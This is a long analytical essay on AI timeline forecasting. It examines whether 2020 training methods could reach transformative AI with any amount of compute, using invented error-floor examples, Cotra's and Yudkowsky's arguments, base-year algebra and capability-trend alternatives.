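The old method in the invented comparison of scaling curves had an error of (C/10^20)^−0.05 after C FLOP of training, so enough computation could bring its error as close to zero as anyone liked. Now give that method a floor of 0.2:

error = 0.2 + 0.8 × (C/10^20)^−0.05

To reach an error of 0.25, the second term has to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, a factor of 16. Because the exponent is so small, that takes 16^20, or about 10^24, times more computation, for a total of about 10^44 FLOP. Without the floor, the same error would take only about 10^32 FLOP. With the floor, an error of 0.21 takes about 10^58 FLOP, and no amount of computation reaches 0.2, because the second term never reaches zero.

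When the target is close to the floor, small changes in its definition matter a great deal. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.21 adds 14 orders of magnitude to the compute required, and lowering it slightly further puts it out of reach of any amount of compute. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about what a method can do and still disagree about whether any amount of compute would be enough, because one of them defines transformative AI slightly more strictly.

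Small training runs may not reveal the floor. Suppose researchers have trained this method with 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. The curve (C/10^20)^−0.038, which has no floor, fits their results almost as well:

| Training computation | Error with a floor of 0.2 | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 0.453 | 0.417 |
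| 10^44 FLOP | 0.250 | 0.122 |

Within the tested range, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.004. If repeated runs of the same method vary by that much, researchers can't tell which curve the method follows. Yet the curve without a floor reaches 0.25 at about 7 × 10^35 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude less compute than on the curve with a floor, and reaches 0.2 at about 2.5 × 10^38 FLOP.

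Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a temporary weakness as permanent. In 2020, models were poor at learning new skills quickly, and more training at the same scale might have suggested that they always would be. Cotra thought it plausible that the models were too small.

Language models pose a further difficulty because their published scaling laws already include a floor below which loss cannot fall. Hoffmann and colleagues' constant of 1.69 is supposed to represent the unpredictability of human text, which no method could remove. But researchers get the constant by fitting a curve to transformers' results, so if transformers had a floor of their own, slightly above the unpredictability of the text, the constant would include that extra loss. Epoch AI's Direct Approach subtracts the whole constant, so a model stuck at its own floor would look nearly perfect, although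 a judge could still tell it apart from a human. The method gives a finite requirement for every passage length because its formula lets the remaining gap shrink indefinitely, which assumes that some scale is enough.

### Cotra's case that some amount would be enough

The best argument that some amount of computation would be enough with 2020 methods starts from evolution. Natural selection is a local search, which tries small changes to what already exists and keeps the ones that work. It produced human intelligence, using about 10^41 FLOP in animal nervous systems by Cotra's estimate. Gradient descent is also a local search. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes a passage in which Cotra makes her whole framework, including its probabilities, depend on her being right that training one very large model is "possible at all due to the theoretical feasibility of local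 search".

Cotra is 90% confident that 2020 methods would produce transformative AI with about as much computation as the evolution anchor estimates, or less, given the necessary data and environments. The anchor therefore serves as a rough ceiling as well as one of six estimates. She could accept someone putting a 25% chance on this being false but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

She is confident partly because researchers had already achieved so much with so little computation. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than a second of evolution. If 2020 methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. The comparison is a little unfair to evolution, which did not select for the ability to play StarCraft. Her other examples, recognising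 objects and controlling movement, are better, because natural selection strongly favoured both abilities in animals, and AI systems had made substantial progress on them with far less computation than evolution used.

Evolution also wasted computation on large populations and noisy tests of ability. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its environment can support, not on how many are needed to find intelligence efficiently.

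Cotra's remaining argument rests on the size of 10^41 FLOP, which is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. A developer with that much could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time, on far more data than existing trends would call for. She doubts that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since most of them never consider one. An expert who is very pessimistic about machine learning may be thinking only of runs that somebody could pay for. This is a good reason not to be certain of failure, but a weaker reason to be 90% confident of success, because the optimists haven't seen such a run either.

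The argument from evolution also has a selection problem. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, however unlikely that was. If only one planet in a million with a similar history produced intelligence, a typical search would need about a million times more computation, or 10^47 FLOP, which is still a finite amount.

A more serious gap is that evolution searched through genomes, in a real world that nobody had to simulate. Its success shows that some local search can find intelligence, but not that gradient descent can do so by adjusting the parameters of a network like GPT-3. Cotra's neural network hypotheses address that question more directly.

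She calls the long-horizon hypothesis, with its median of 10^38 FLOP, a "naive default" that leans conservative. It scales up ordinary networks and assumes no shortcut for learning skills that play out over months or years. She is 80% confident that this or something cheaper would work with 2020 methods. If it would not, she sees two likely explanations:

- **The optimisation is fundamentally limited.** Some setting of the network's parameters would make a transformative model, but gradient descent, or anything else researchers could design in a few years, gets stuck in bad solutions before finding it.
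- **The estimates are too small.** The methods work, but the model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or it needs vastly more than ten data points per parameter.

Only limited optimisation could mean that no amount of computation would be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra sees no strong reason to expect this limitation, since simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful behaviours. One of these, language modelling, seems to be an ingredient of many transformative tasks. She can understand someone putting the 80% estimate closer to a third, but not much lower.

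A forecaster who accepted both pessimistic figures would assign a one-third probability to needing no more compute than the long-horizon requirement, and a three-quarters probability to needing no more than the evolution anchor. The median would then be close to the evolution anchor, about six orders of magnitude above Cotra's.

Cotra's category of breakthroughs, which make an "astronomically large" or "impossible" training problem feasible, also allows for the possibility that 2020 methods would fail. A software multiplier can represent a breakthrough on an astronomically large problem, but not on an impossible one, which had no finite compute requirement to reduce.

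Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and lists this first among his notable assumptions and limitations. In his framework, developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, without discovering a new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI). Because he uses Cotra's distribution, his forecast relies on her argument that such an amount exists. That argument has to be somewhat stronger to support his more demanding target.

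### Yudkowsky's case that old methods run out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the assumption is probably false. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he tests it against the history of computer science. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two or three years, then older methods with a modest amount of extra computation should reproduce newer results. He works out two consequences:

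- Researchers should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its computation and no techniques invented after 2017, including the transformer.
- They should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and only the technology of 2006.

In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks of several layers without the training signal vanishing or exploding. Yudkowsky estimates that the assumed rate implies about a 50-fold gain in efficiency between then and 2021. If so, 2006 methods with 50 times the computation should have been able to match any 2021 result, which he finds plainly absurd.

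The language example shows that the assumed rate is wrong, but it doesn't show that the old methods had a limit that more computation couldn't overcome. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs needed far more than twice the computation of transformers, as Yudkowsky expected, but they kept improving along their own straight line. Even at the extrapolated ratio of about 350, LSTMs would match transformers if given enough computation.

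The Go example is more worrying. Yudkowsky argues that the methods of 2006 had no good way of using more computation. Wider networks helped little, and deeper ones didn't work. He says the 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families because nobody knew how to get a better result by putting the same effort into one larger model. He makes the same point about support vector machines, an older method that sorts examples by finding the best boundary between them. Adding computation did not keep improving their answers, so one could guess early on that they would never lead to human-level AI.

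Astral Codex Ten reprints an exchange in which Paul Christiano, Cotra's adviser, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern engine. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation during play, whereas modern hardware would have cut that spending more than 1,000-fold. But Christiano adds that at the 2015 level of play, "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance", so there is no practical savings ratio between the old and new programs at that level.

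A method with a floor behaves in the same way. The invented method with a floor of 0.2 needs about 300 times more computation to reach an error of 0.5 than the otherwise identical method without a floor. It needs a trillion times more to reach 0.25, and no amount of computation gets it to 0.2. A researcher who measured only the ratio at 0.5 would have no reason to suspect this limit.

In the same exchange, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether support vector machines could match modern image classifiers with any amount of computation, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that every algorithm improves with more computation over some range, with steeply diminishing returns beyond it. He suggested that one of the main advantages of newer algorithms is a much larger range. Kosoy doubted that performance would keep rising smoothly with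 computation from one algorithm to a very different one. If Xu is right, 2020 methods also have such a range, and whether they could reach transformative AI depends on whether the range extends that far. His view also explains why computation could drive most of the progress even if every individual method eventually stalls.

Yudkowsky mostly suspects that if someone scaled the exact GPT architecture to the size Cotra calculates and trained it with then-current techniques, its loss would level off "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He guesses that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist at the time, so it is hard to know what level of ability he had in mind. He offers no measurement or mechanism to support a limit at that level. His evidence is mainly that earlier methods reached their limits, and he acknowledges that deep learning, unlike them,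 had shown no obvious limit yet. The history of support vector machines is therefore a weaker guide to transformers.

Karnofsky reversed the verdict, calling a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". He thinks something not far from the GPT architecture would be a strong contender to produce transformative AI, but he doesn't think that exact architecture would. He also assumes decades of further innovation and new training environments. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore about frozen methods, while Karnofsky's is about methods with far more development than the two to five years that the adaptation reading allows, so a reader could accept both. Karnofsky's claim supports an upper limit on the date of transformative AI but leaves open whether anybody could have built it with 2020 methods.

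Transformative AI could arrive soon by another method even if 2020 methods could not reach it with any amount of compute, so a floor on the compute those methods need does not imply a later arrival. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy asks how its estimate can be too high if it also isn't an upper bound. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims. He thinks the biological comparison provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and he expects AI earlier than Cotra does for other reasons.

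### The upended ship

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the objection with an imaginary scientist in Victorian Britain who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and is, by his rough measurement, 220 miles across, so he concludes that ships will be able to travel through space once they are 220 miles long. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long, and if ships double in length every 18 years, they will be long enough in 2052, which is also the median year in Cotra's forecast. The scientist's error is to extrapolate an easily measured quantity when the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a rocket.

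Alexander also gives the reply. Computation and know-how can substitute for each other to some extent, so even people with no idea how to build a mind could get one by brute force. They could re-run evolution, play Go by searching every possible continuation, or use AIXI, a theoretical design that is guaranteed to do very well with infinite computation. On this view, better algorithms only reduce the computation needed for things that are already possible, and Cotra has already allowed for that. Alexander then has the Victorian scientist make the same defence, arguing that people could always stand a ship on its end and climb up it into space, and that shipbuilders are just looking for a more efficient way.

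Space conventionally starts about 100 kilometres up, which is 500 times the length of the *Great Eastern*, an iron ship launched in 1858. "Reaching space takes a 100-kilometre ship with 1858 methods" is a definite statement, and the trend in ship length, if extended, would have reached 100 kilometres around 2020. Rockets carried a person into space in 1961, and no measurement of progress in shipbuilding would have helped anyone convert the 100 kilometres into a requirement for rockets. The 1858 methods might also not work at any scale, because an iron ship standing on its end would collapse under its own weight long before it was 100 kilometres tall.

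Of three brute-force methods for AI that Alexander describes, only re-running evolution could give a finite training requirement for a target that limits computation at run time. AIXI needs infinite computation. Searching every continuation in Go takes no training, but the game has about 10^170 legal positions, so the run-time limit rules the method out. Re-running evolution takes an enormous amount of computation, but all of it happens during the search, and the result is something like a brain, which takes little computation to run.

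A forecaster has to decide whether re-running evolution counts as a 2020 method. If it does, the requirement is probably finite, and roughly 10^41 FLOP is a natural first guess at its upper limit. But that figure doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2020. Yudkowsky imagines giving a hypercomputer to the people of 1960, and he supposes that their least compute-intensive quick route to human-level AI would be a massive evolutionary tournament among computer programs, at about 10^43 operations. The two figures differ only because they use different estimates of evolution's computation.

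The forecaster also could not divide 10^41 FLOP by the compute savings that researchers have measured, because those ratios compare newer networks with older ones. If the 2020 method needing the least compute to reach transformative AI were a simulation of evolution, the relevant ratio would compare that simulation with whatever method developers eventually use. Nobody has measured that ratio at a level of performance close to transformative AI.

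If evolution doesn't count, the requirement refers to the kind of training developers did in 2020. The number would then depend on 2020 methods, and improvements since then would plausibly reduce it. But the number exists only if scaling up that kind of training would eventually produce transformative AI, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Whether brute-force search counts as a 2020 method matters less than it seems, because a training requirement is the least computation that would work. Brute force sets the requirement only when ordinary training fails or needs more computation than evolution used. Cotra gives an 80% probability that ordinary training, or another method needing less computation than the evolution anchor, would work. The requirement is then finite and informative about 2020. In the other 20%, either brute-force search sets the requirement, which makes it uninformative about 2020,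 or the requirement is larger than any of her estimates, if it exists at all. Yudkowsky would put most of his probability on these cases. The dispute is therefore about how far a scaling curve extends, and the definition of "algorithm" only determines what to call the result if the curve stops.

### Evidence since 2020

Alexander revisited the dispute in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting a shift that nobody could treat as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the one that made aeroplanes impossible to build in 1900 but possible in 1920. He found that no such shift had occurred, since the scaling laws had mostly held and researchers could express improvements in methods as effective compute.

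Alexander identifies two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, but Cotra's figures already reflected this. The length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use much more computation while answering. He thinks this second change was interesting but fell well short of a new paradigm. It affected a quantity Cotra wasn't forecasting, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter to a forecast that spans about twelve orders of magnitude.

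The success of later models is good evidence against general pessimism about neural networks, but only indirect evidence about 2020 methods, because those models used methods from 2023, 2024 and 2025. If every improvement since 2020 acted like a multiplier on computation, 2020 methods would probably have reached the same abilities with larger runs. But if some improvements removed a limit that more computation could not overcome, 2020 methods might never have reached those abilities. The history of AI since 2020 would look much the same in either case.

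The finding that effective compute can express the improvements also depends partly on the assumptions behind the measure. Ho and colleagues' formula, for example, puts no ceiling on capability, so it gives an amount of computation at which GPT-4's methods would match GPT-5 even if no amount would be enough.

If the older methods have a floor, the savings ratio should instead increase sharply on harder tasks. Alexander reports that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. He attributes this to researchers having already found most of the improvements for easy tasks. A floor would produce the same pattern, and so would two straight curves with different slopes. To distinguish them, researchers would need to follow the older method over many orders of magnitude of compute and see whether its curve bends.

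The most reassuring measurement comes from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which a transformer with four older components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one. Such changes seem to act like multipliers on compute, so the unit probably accounts well for at least some of the difference between 2020 methods and later ones. However, the experiments held the training text constant and measured prediction loss, and the largest change in how developers train models since 2020 involves neither.

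### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models are the hardest recent case to judge under "FLOP with 2020 algorithms", partly because it isn't obvious whether they count as a post-2020 invention.

Cotra sketched something close to reasoning models in July 2020. She suggested training code-writing models with rewards for code that runs without errors and passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program does what it should. A version of the model might write some of the tests itself. Reviewers' ratings and human collaborators' suggested edits could also count towards the reward. On the adaptation reading, reasoning models could therefore be 2020 methods that took longer than expected to mature. Their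 success would support her claim that 2020 methods could go a long way.

On the frozen reading, reasoning models are a new method, and the question is whether a larger model trained only to predict text would eventually match them. One possibility is that reinforcement learning acts like a multiplier on compute. The OpenAI result that Davidson cites, in which picking the best of 100 solutions helped as much as making the model 30 times larger, supports this. If reasoning training is equivalent to a factor of 30, or even 1,000, then its benefit can be expressed as effective compute, and a larger text predictor would catch up.

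The 2024 change may instead have raised a ceiling that more compute alone could not. Most published text is finished work, with little of the trial and error that produced it. As a model trained on such text grew larger, its prediction loss might keep falling while its success at long tasks levelled off, because it hadn't learned to notice its own mistakes and try a different approach over hours of effort. In that case, Alexander's point that the change was small on a scale of orders of magnitude wouldn't apply, because no amount of extra compute would make up for its absence.

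An experiment could distinguish the two at scales developers can afford. Researchers would train a series of increasingly large models on text prediction alone, then also train one of the smaller ones with reinforcement learning. They would test all the models on the same long tasks. If the larger text predictors match the score of the smaller model trained with reinforcement learning, the savings ratio at that score is finite. If their scores level off below it, text prediction alone has a limit on those tasks, at least at the scales tried so far.

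The comparison would have to give every model the same limit on computation per task, because with unlimited attempts and a reliable checker, even a weak text predictor would sometimes find the right answer. It would also have to use training text collected before developers released reasoning models. Later text contains those models' reasoning, so a text predictor trained on it would get part of its ability indirectly from reinforcement learning, which it is supposed to do without.

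The result would still cover only a few orders of magnitude. If the larger text predictors caught up, forecasters would have better grounds for treating reasoning training as a multiplier, but a floor could still appear later, as it does in the invented example. If they levelled off, forecasters would know that one 2020 method, used unmodified, falls short on one set of tasks. Cotra could reply, as she had already suggested, that researchers in 2020, given a few years, would have added the reinforcement learning themselves.

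## Using the number in a forecast when the answer may be "no amount"

Forecasters have to make predictions before such experiments are done, and most of them want a base-year requirement only to help estimate a date. Under some conditions, the base year cancels out of the calculation and doesn't affect the date. The same algebra shows what goes wrong when 2020 methods can't reach the target.

### When the base year cancels

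Let R_t be the training requirement with the methods of year t, and P_t the physical compute of the largest run that year. Developers can train the system in the first year in which

P_t ≥ R_t

Nothing here refers to 2020. The base year comes in because nobody can estimate R_t directly for a future year. The forecaster instead divides the 2020 requirement by S_t, the savings ratio between 2020 methods and those of year t:

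R_t = R_2020 / S_t

If S_t is the savings ratio at the target, it equals R_2020 / R_t by definition, so dividing R_2020 by S_t cancels R_2020 and leaves R_t. A forecaster who moves the base year to 2023 divides both the requirement and the savings ratio by the savings factor between 2020 and 2023, so the forecast date stays the same.

In an invented example, the requirement is 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest run in 2020 used 10^23 FLOP. Each year, physical compute grows 3.6-fold and methods become 3 times as efficient at every level of performance.

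| Base year | Requirement in that year's FLOP | Largest run that year | Date, expecting 3-fold software gains | Date, expecting 1.3-fold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^34 | 10^23 FLOP | 2030.6 | 2036.4 |
| 2023 | 3.7 × 10^32 | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2030.6 | 2034.8 |
| 2026 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2030.6 | 2033.2 |

The fourth column shows the cancellation. In the last column, the forecaster has the right requirement for the base year but expects methods to improve by only 30% a year afterwards, as Cotra and Davidson did. The forecast date then depends on the base year, because each later base year replaces three years of the mistaken 30% rate with actual progress.

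### What breaks the cancellation

The most common mismatch is applying a savings ratio measured at one level of performance to a requirement set at another. Cotra started from the AlexNet comparison, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she adds that the time needed to solve a standard set of linear programming problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but can't do the same for the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one.

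Astral Codex Ten argues for adjusting in the opposite direction, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. Measurements from frontier models support the faster rate, but they were also taken below the transformative level. Astral Codex Ten also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the forecast was overconfident partly because it treated algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a distribution. In the invented example, choosing 3-fold instead of 1.3-fold moves the date by almost six years.

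A limit on future progress can cause the same trouble. Epoch AI notes that Cotra caps the gains from better algorithms at a level that differs between her hypotheses. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the most weight, the requirement falls a thousandfold, from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10^31 by 2100. If methods have become three times more efficient each year at the target, about 730-fold of that reduction had already happened by 2026. A forecaster who moves the base year to 2026 should therefore allow only a further factor of about 1.4. Allowing another thousandfold from 2026 would bring the total reduction to more than 700,000-fold.

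Counting the same improvement in both the requirement and the savings ratio also breaks the cancellation.

The calculation fails completely if the target is unreachable with 2020 algorithms. R_2020 is then infinite, as is the savings ratio of any later method that reaches the target, and infinity divided by infinity is undefined. The condition P_t ≥ R_t still makes sense, and developers may still meet it in a definite year, but the forecaster can't calculate that year from R_2020.

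### Three ways to treat an unreachable target

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050 if some amount of computation would be enough to reach it with 2020 methods. Call this probability F, and let u be the probability that no amount would be enough.

Cotra counts the unreachable case as a failure, which gives (1 − u) × F. She assumes that if the 2020 requirement is larger than the evolution anchor, nobody will develop transformative AI in the rest of this century, and she calls this assumption "somewhat conservative". She couldn't estimate the requirement if it lay above all her hypotheses, so she drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" on her chart to represent the 10% probability of this case. Its position doesn't affect the dates.

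A second treatment allows for a breakthrough. If there is a constant chance h each year that someone discovers a method that works, the probability over n years is

(1 − u) × F + u × (1 − (1 − h)^n)

A 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough gives a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. The last option is to report F alone and state that it holds only if the target is reachable.

| Probability that the target is unreachable | No transformative AI in that case | 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough | Forecast conditional on reachability |
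|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 56.6% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% | 60% |

If the probability of "no amount" is 10%, how a forecast treats it matters less than most of the other inputs. Epoch AI gives Cotra's results as 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These become 52% and 87% if they are conditional on one of her hypotheses being right. They become about 50% and 84% if the cases where none is right instead have a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough from 2020 onwards.

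If the probability of "no amount" is 50%, the choice of treatment determines the forecast. Cotra's treatment can't give AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by any date this century, however fast computation grows, so the median date is after 2100. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about 2020 methods would get a very late date from it, although Yudkowsky expects AI sooner than Cotra does.

Cotra's treatment needs no additional parameter, and it errs in a known direction, toward probabilities that are too low. But it sets the chance of a breakthrough to zero for eighty years, which she doesn't believe. According to Epoch AI, she thinks her model underestimates the probability of transformative AI at distant dates, because researchers will probably have found paths that don't rely on scaling up 2020 methods. The treatment also handles a requirement of 10^43 FLOP the same way as an infinite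 one, even though ordinary improvements could bring 10^43 within reach if they continued for long enough.

Including a yearly chance of a breakthrough corrects that error, but there is hardly any evidence for choosing its value. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such breakthrough came in the six years to early 2026. The probability of that was 94% if the yearly chance was 1%, and 53% if it was 10%, so this barely favours the lower figure. Over 30 years, a 1% yearly chance gives a 26% probability of a breakthrough, and a 10% yearly chance gives 96%. If there is a 50% probability that the target is unreachable without a breakthrough, the forecast for 2050 ranges from 43% to 78%, depending on the yearly chance.

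After a breakthrough, developers would also have to scale up the new method. If that takes five years, only breakthroughs in the first 25 years count, and the 43% falls to 41%.

The formula is also inconsistent, because it allows breakthroughs only when 2020 methods can't reach the target, although researchers would look for better methods in either case. Once h is above about 3%, it even gives a higher probability by 2050 if the old methods fail than if they work. Astral Codex Ten attributes a more consistent version to Yudkowsky, in which either deep learning succeeds soon or somebody finds a new paradigm first. If the two routes are independent and the yearly chance of a new paradigm is 1%, the probability in the reachable case rises from 60% to 70%. The total is then 66% if there is a 10% chance that the target is unreachable, and 48% if there is a 50% chance. The 66% is higher than the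 original conditional forecast because that forecast counted only the scaling route.

A forecast conditional on reachability, such as Davidson's, avoids all these guesses, but it is not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who thinks the target is almost certainly reachable and someone who thinks it is 50% likely to be reachable can both publish "60% by 2050", and a reader who misses the condition will think they agree. Printing u next to F prevents this confusion and lets readers substitute their own value of u.

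### Moving the base year forward

A forecaster can also choose a later base year, because "reachable" always means reachable with the methods of some date. If an ordinary improvement in 2022 removed a limit of 2020 methods, the requirement is infinite in 2020 FLOP but finite in 2023 FLOP. A forecaster who uses 2023 as the base year then doesn't have to predict that improvement, because it has already happened.

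Moving the base year, or re-basing, means lowering the requirement by however much newer algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach the target, and revising the probabilities. Cotra notes that distributions for future years would put more weight on small amounts of computation, possibly including amounts below 10^23 FLOP, which she had ruled out for 2020.

The weight on "unreachable" also changes with new evidence. Epoch AI reports that Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at 8%. If none has arrived by then, her original 10% on "unreachable" becomes 10 out of the remaining 92, or about 11%. If none has arrived by 2050, it rises to 19%, and by 2100 to 45%. A forecaster who re-bases every few years and keeps writing 10% is ignoring this evidence. Success on hard tasks would lower the weight, since it makes a low limit on current methods less likely.

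A re-based forecast can't be compared with older ones, because converting its figure back into 2020 FLOP requires a savings ratio at the target, and that ratio may not exist.

### Linking one year to the next

Price statisticians have a similar problem. Smartphones weren't sold in 1970, so nobody can say what today's typical shopping basket would have cost then. Statistical offices therefore update the basket regularly. They price the old and new baskets in a period when both are on sale, calculate the price change over each short stretch, and multiply the changes together. The resulting chained index covers fifty years even though no single basket was on sale throughout.

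Researchers could link training methods in the same way. They would compare 2021 methods with 2020 methods at a performance level both can reach, then 2022 methods with 2021 methods, and multiply the savings. This requires only that the methods of neighbouring years overlap in the levels they can reach. Epoch AI's approach, which treats a software improvement as a sideways shift of the scaling curve, requires the old curve to reach the new level.

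The method with an error floor of 0.2 from the earlier example can stand for 2020. Suppose a 2023 method has a floor of 0.1 and a 2026 method has none, and that all three errors fall towards their floors with the same exponent. They need roughly this much computation:

| Method | Floor | Error 0.5 | Error 0.25 | Error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.2 | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 10^44 FLOP | No amount |
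| 2023 | 0.1 | 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^35 FLOP | 10^45 FLOP |
| 2026 | None | 10^26 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

Reaching an error of 0.15 would be impossible with 2020 algorithms at any amount of compute, but would take 10^45 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and 3 × 10^36 FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

Researchers can estimate the saving from the 2020 method to the 2026 one by multiplying the savings between successive methods. At an error of 0.5, the 2023 method saves about 30-fold over the 2020 one. By the time researchers compare the 2023 and 2026 methods, models have improved, so they use an error of 0.25 and find a saving of about 3,300-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 100,000-fold. If they had measured both savings at 0.5, the product would have been about 300-fold, the same as the direct comparison of the 2020 and 2026 methods at that error. The direct saving is a trillionfold at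 0.25 and infinite at 0.15.

The linked figure is finite and describes progress along the path developers took. It depends on the performance levels at which researchers happened to compare methods, and it isn't the savings ratio at any one level. It can't convert a 2020 requirement for error 0.15 into 2026 FLOP, because there is no 2020 requirement to convert. It also can't show whether the 2026 method has a floor of its own just below the errors tested so far. A forecaster can use linking to estimate how fast methods have been improving, then combine that rate with a new estimate of the requirement for the latest methods. This still assumes the recent rate will hold at the target.

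### One advance, measured in two units

An exchange between Davidson and a reader shows how much the choice of methods can matter. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms without additional computation. Davidson and Houlden write that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require software to become 30 orders of magnitude more efficient, unless a paradigm shift brought massive progress without much increase in effective compute. They thought the paradigm shift more likely.

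This confused the reader. If capabilities rise, effective compute rises by definition, because it is the amount of computation the old methods would need to match them. The reader suggested that the old methods might need an infinite amount.

Davidson replied that the gain could be more than ten orders of magnitude in the old paradigm's units but only a couple in the new one's. He imagined a paradigm in which doubling computation raises capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten orders of magnitude in the old units is three and a third thousandfold increases, which the new paradigm would match with three and a third doublings, or about ten times more computation. A hundredfold gain in the new units would be worth about 20 orders of magnitude in the old ones.

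The "no amount" case is an extreme form of scale-dependent improvement. In Davidson's example, the new scaling curve is about ten times steeper than the old one, but both keep rising, so the number stays finite. The answer would be "no amount" if the old curve levelled off before reaching the required performance.

Suppose effective compute is 10^30 in 2020 FLOP when such a paradigm arrives, the old and new methods are equally good at that size, and the requirement is 10^34. A developer then does a training run ten times larger with the new method. Effective compute is now 10^31 in the new paradigm's units, a thousand times too little, but 10^40 in 2020 FLOP, a million times more than necessary. The right figure to compare with the requirement is 10^40, because the requirement is in 2020 FLOP. But researchers would naturally report the tenfold increase, since they can measure it without training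 an old-style model ten billion times larger.

### Years of progress

Davidson and Houlden express most of their results in "years of AI progress", meaning progress at recent rates from computation and software together. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three such years into less than one calendar year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. Readers can understand this unit by remembering how much AI advanced in, say, the three years up to a given date, without having to imagine 2020 methods reaching a transformative level.

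Forecasters usually have to convert the unit back into computation before they can calculate with it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after AI takes over AI research, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. They call this 6 to 16 years of progress because effective training compute had recently grown about tenfold a year. Their median guess is that software progress would at first be 8 times faster than in 2020 to 2024. If software had been improving threefold a year and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, that speed-up would produce a little over four years of progress per calendar year.

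After a paradigm shift like the one in Davidson's reply, the conversion works only in the old paradigm's units. The unit also changes if "recent" progress speeds up, unless the forecaster fixes the reference years, which brings back a base period. Someone still has to judge whether transformative AI is five or fifty years of progress away, and few people have a method for that.

### Trends in what AI can do

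The most direct alternative is to extrapolate a measured ability. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who extends that trend to month-long tasks doesn't need to estimate a training requirement or a savings ratio. The trend already includes several changes of method, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether 2019 methods could have matched newer ones in 2025.

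Extending the line in calendar time assumes that whatever produced it will continue, including the growth in computation. Whitfill and colleagues put computation back in without a base year. In their model, where experimental compute drives progress in methods, constant past growth in both time horizon and research computation implies that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

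The formula no longer includes the software level or the requirement. If the growth rate of computation halves, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI that does month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives 7 years later than the simple trend implies.

The derivation still implicitly relies on effective compute. It assumes that better methods multiply computation by the same factor at every scale, and that time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from data up to 2025. Because a power law never flattens, this assumes that any horizon can be reached with enough effective compute. The Llama and Qwen models they tested did level off somewhat at the largest sizes, though a straight line fitted better after the Chinchilla correction.

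The forecaster also has to say how long a horizon is enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, though that might correspond to quite different numbers on METR's graph. Going from three weeks to three months takes about two doublings, or a little over a year at the old pace. That uncertainty is much smaller than 13 orders of magnitude in FLOP, but it concerns only software tasks, and a transformed economy would need AI to do many other things.

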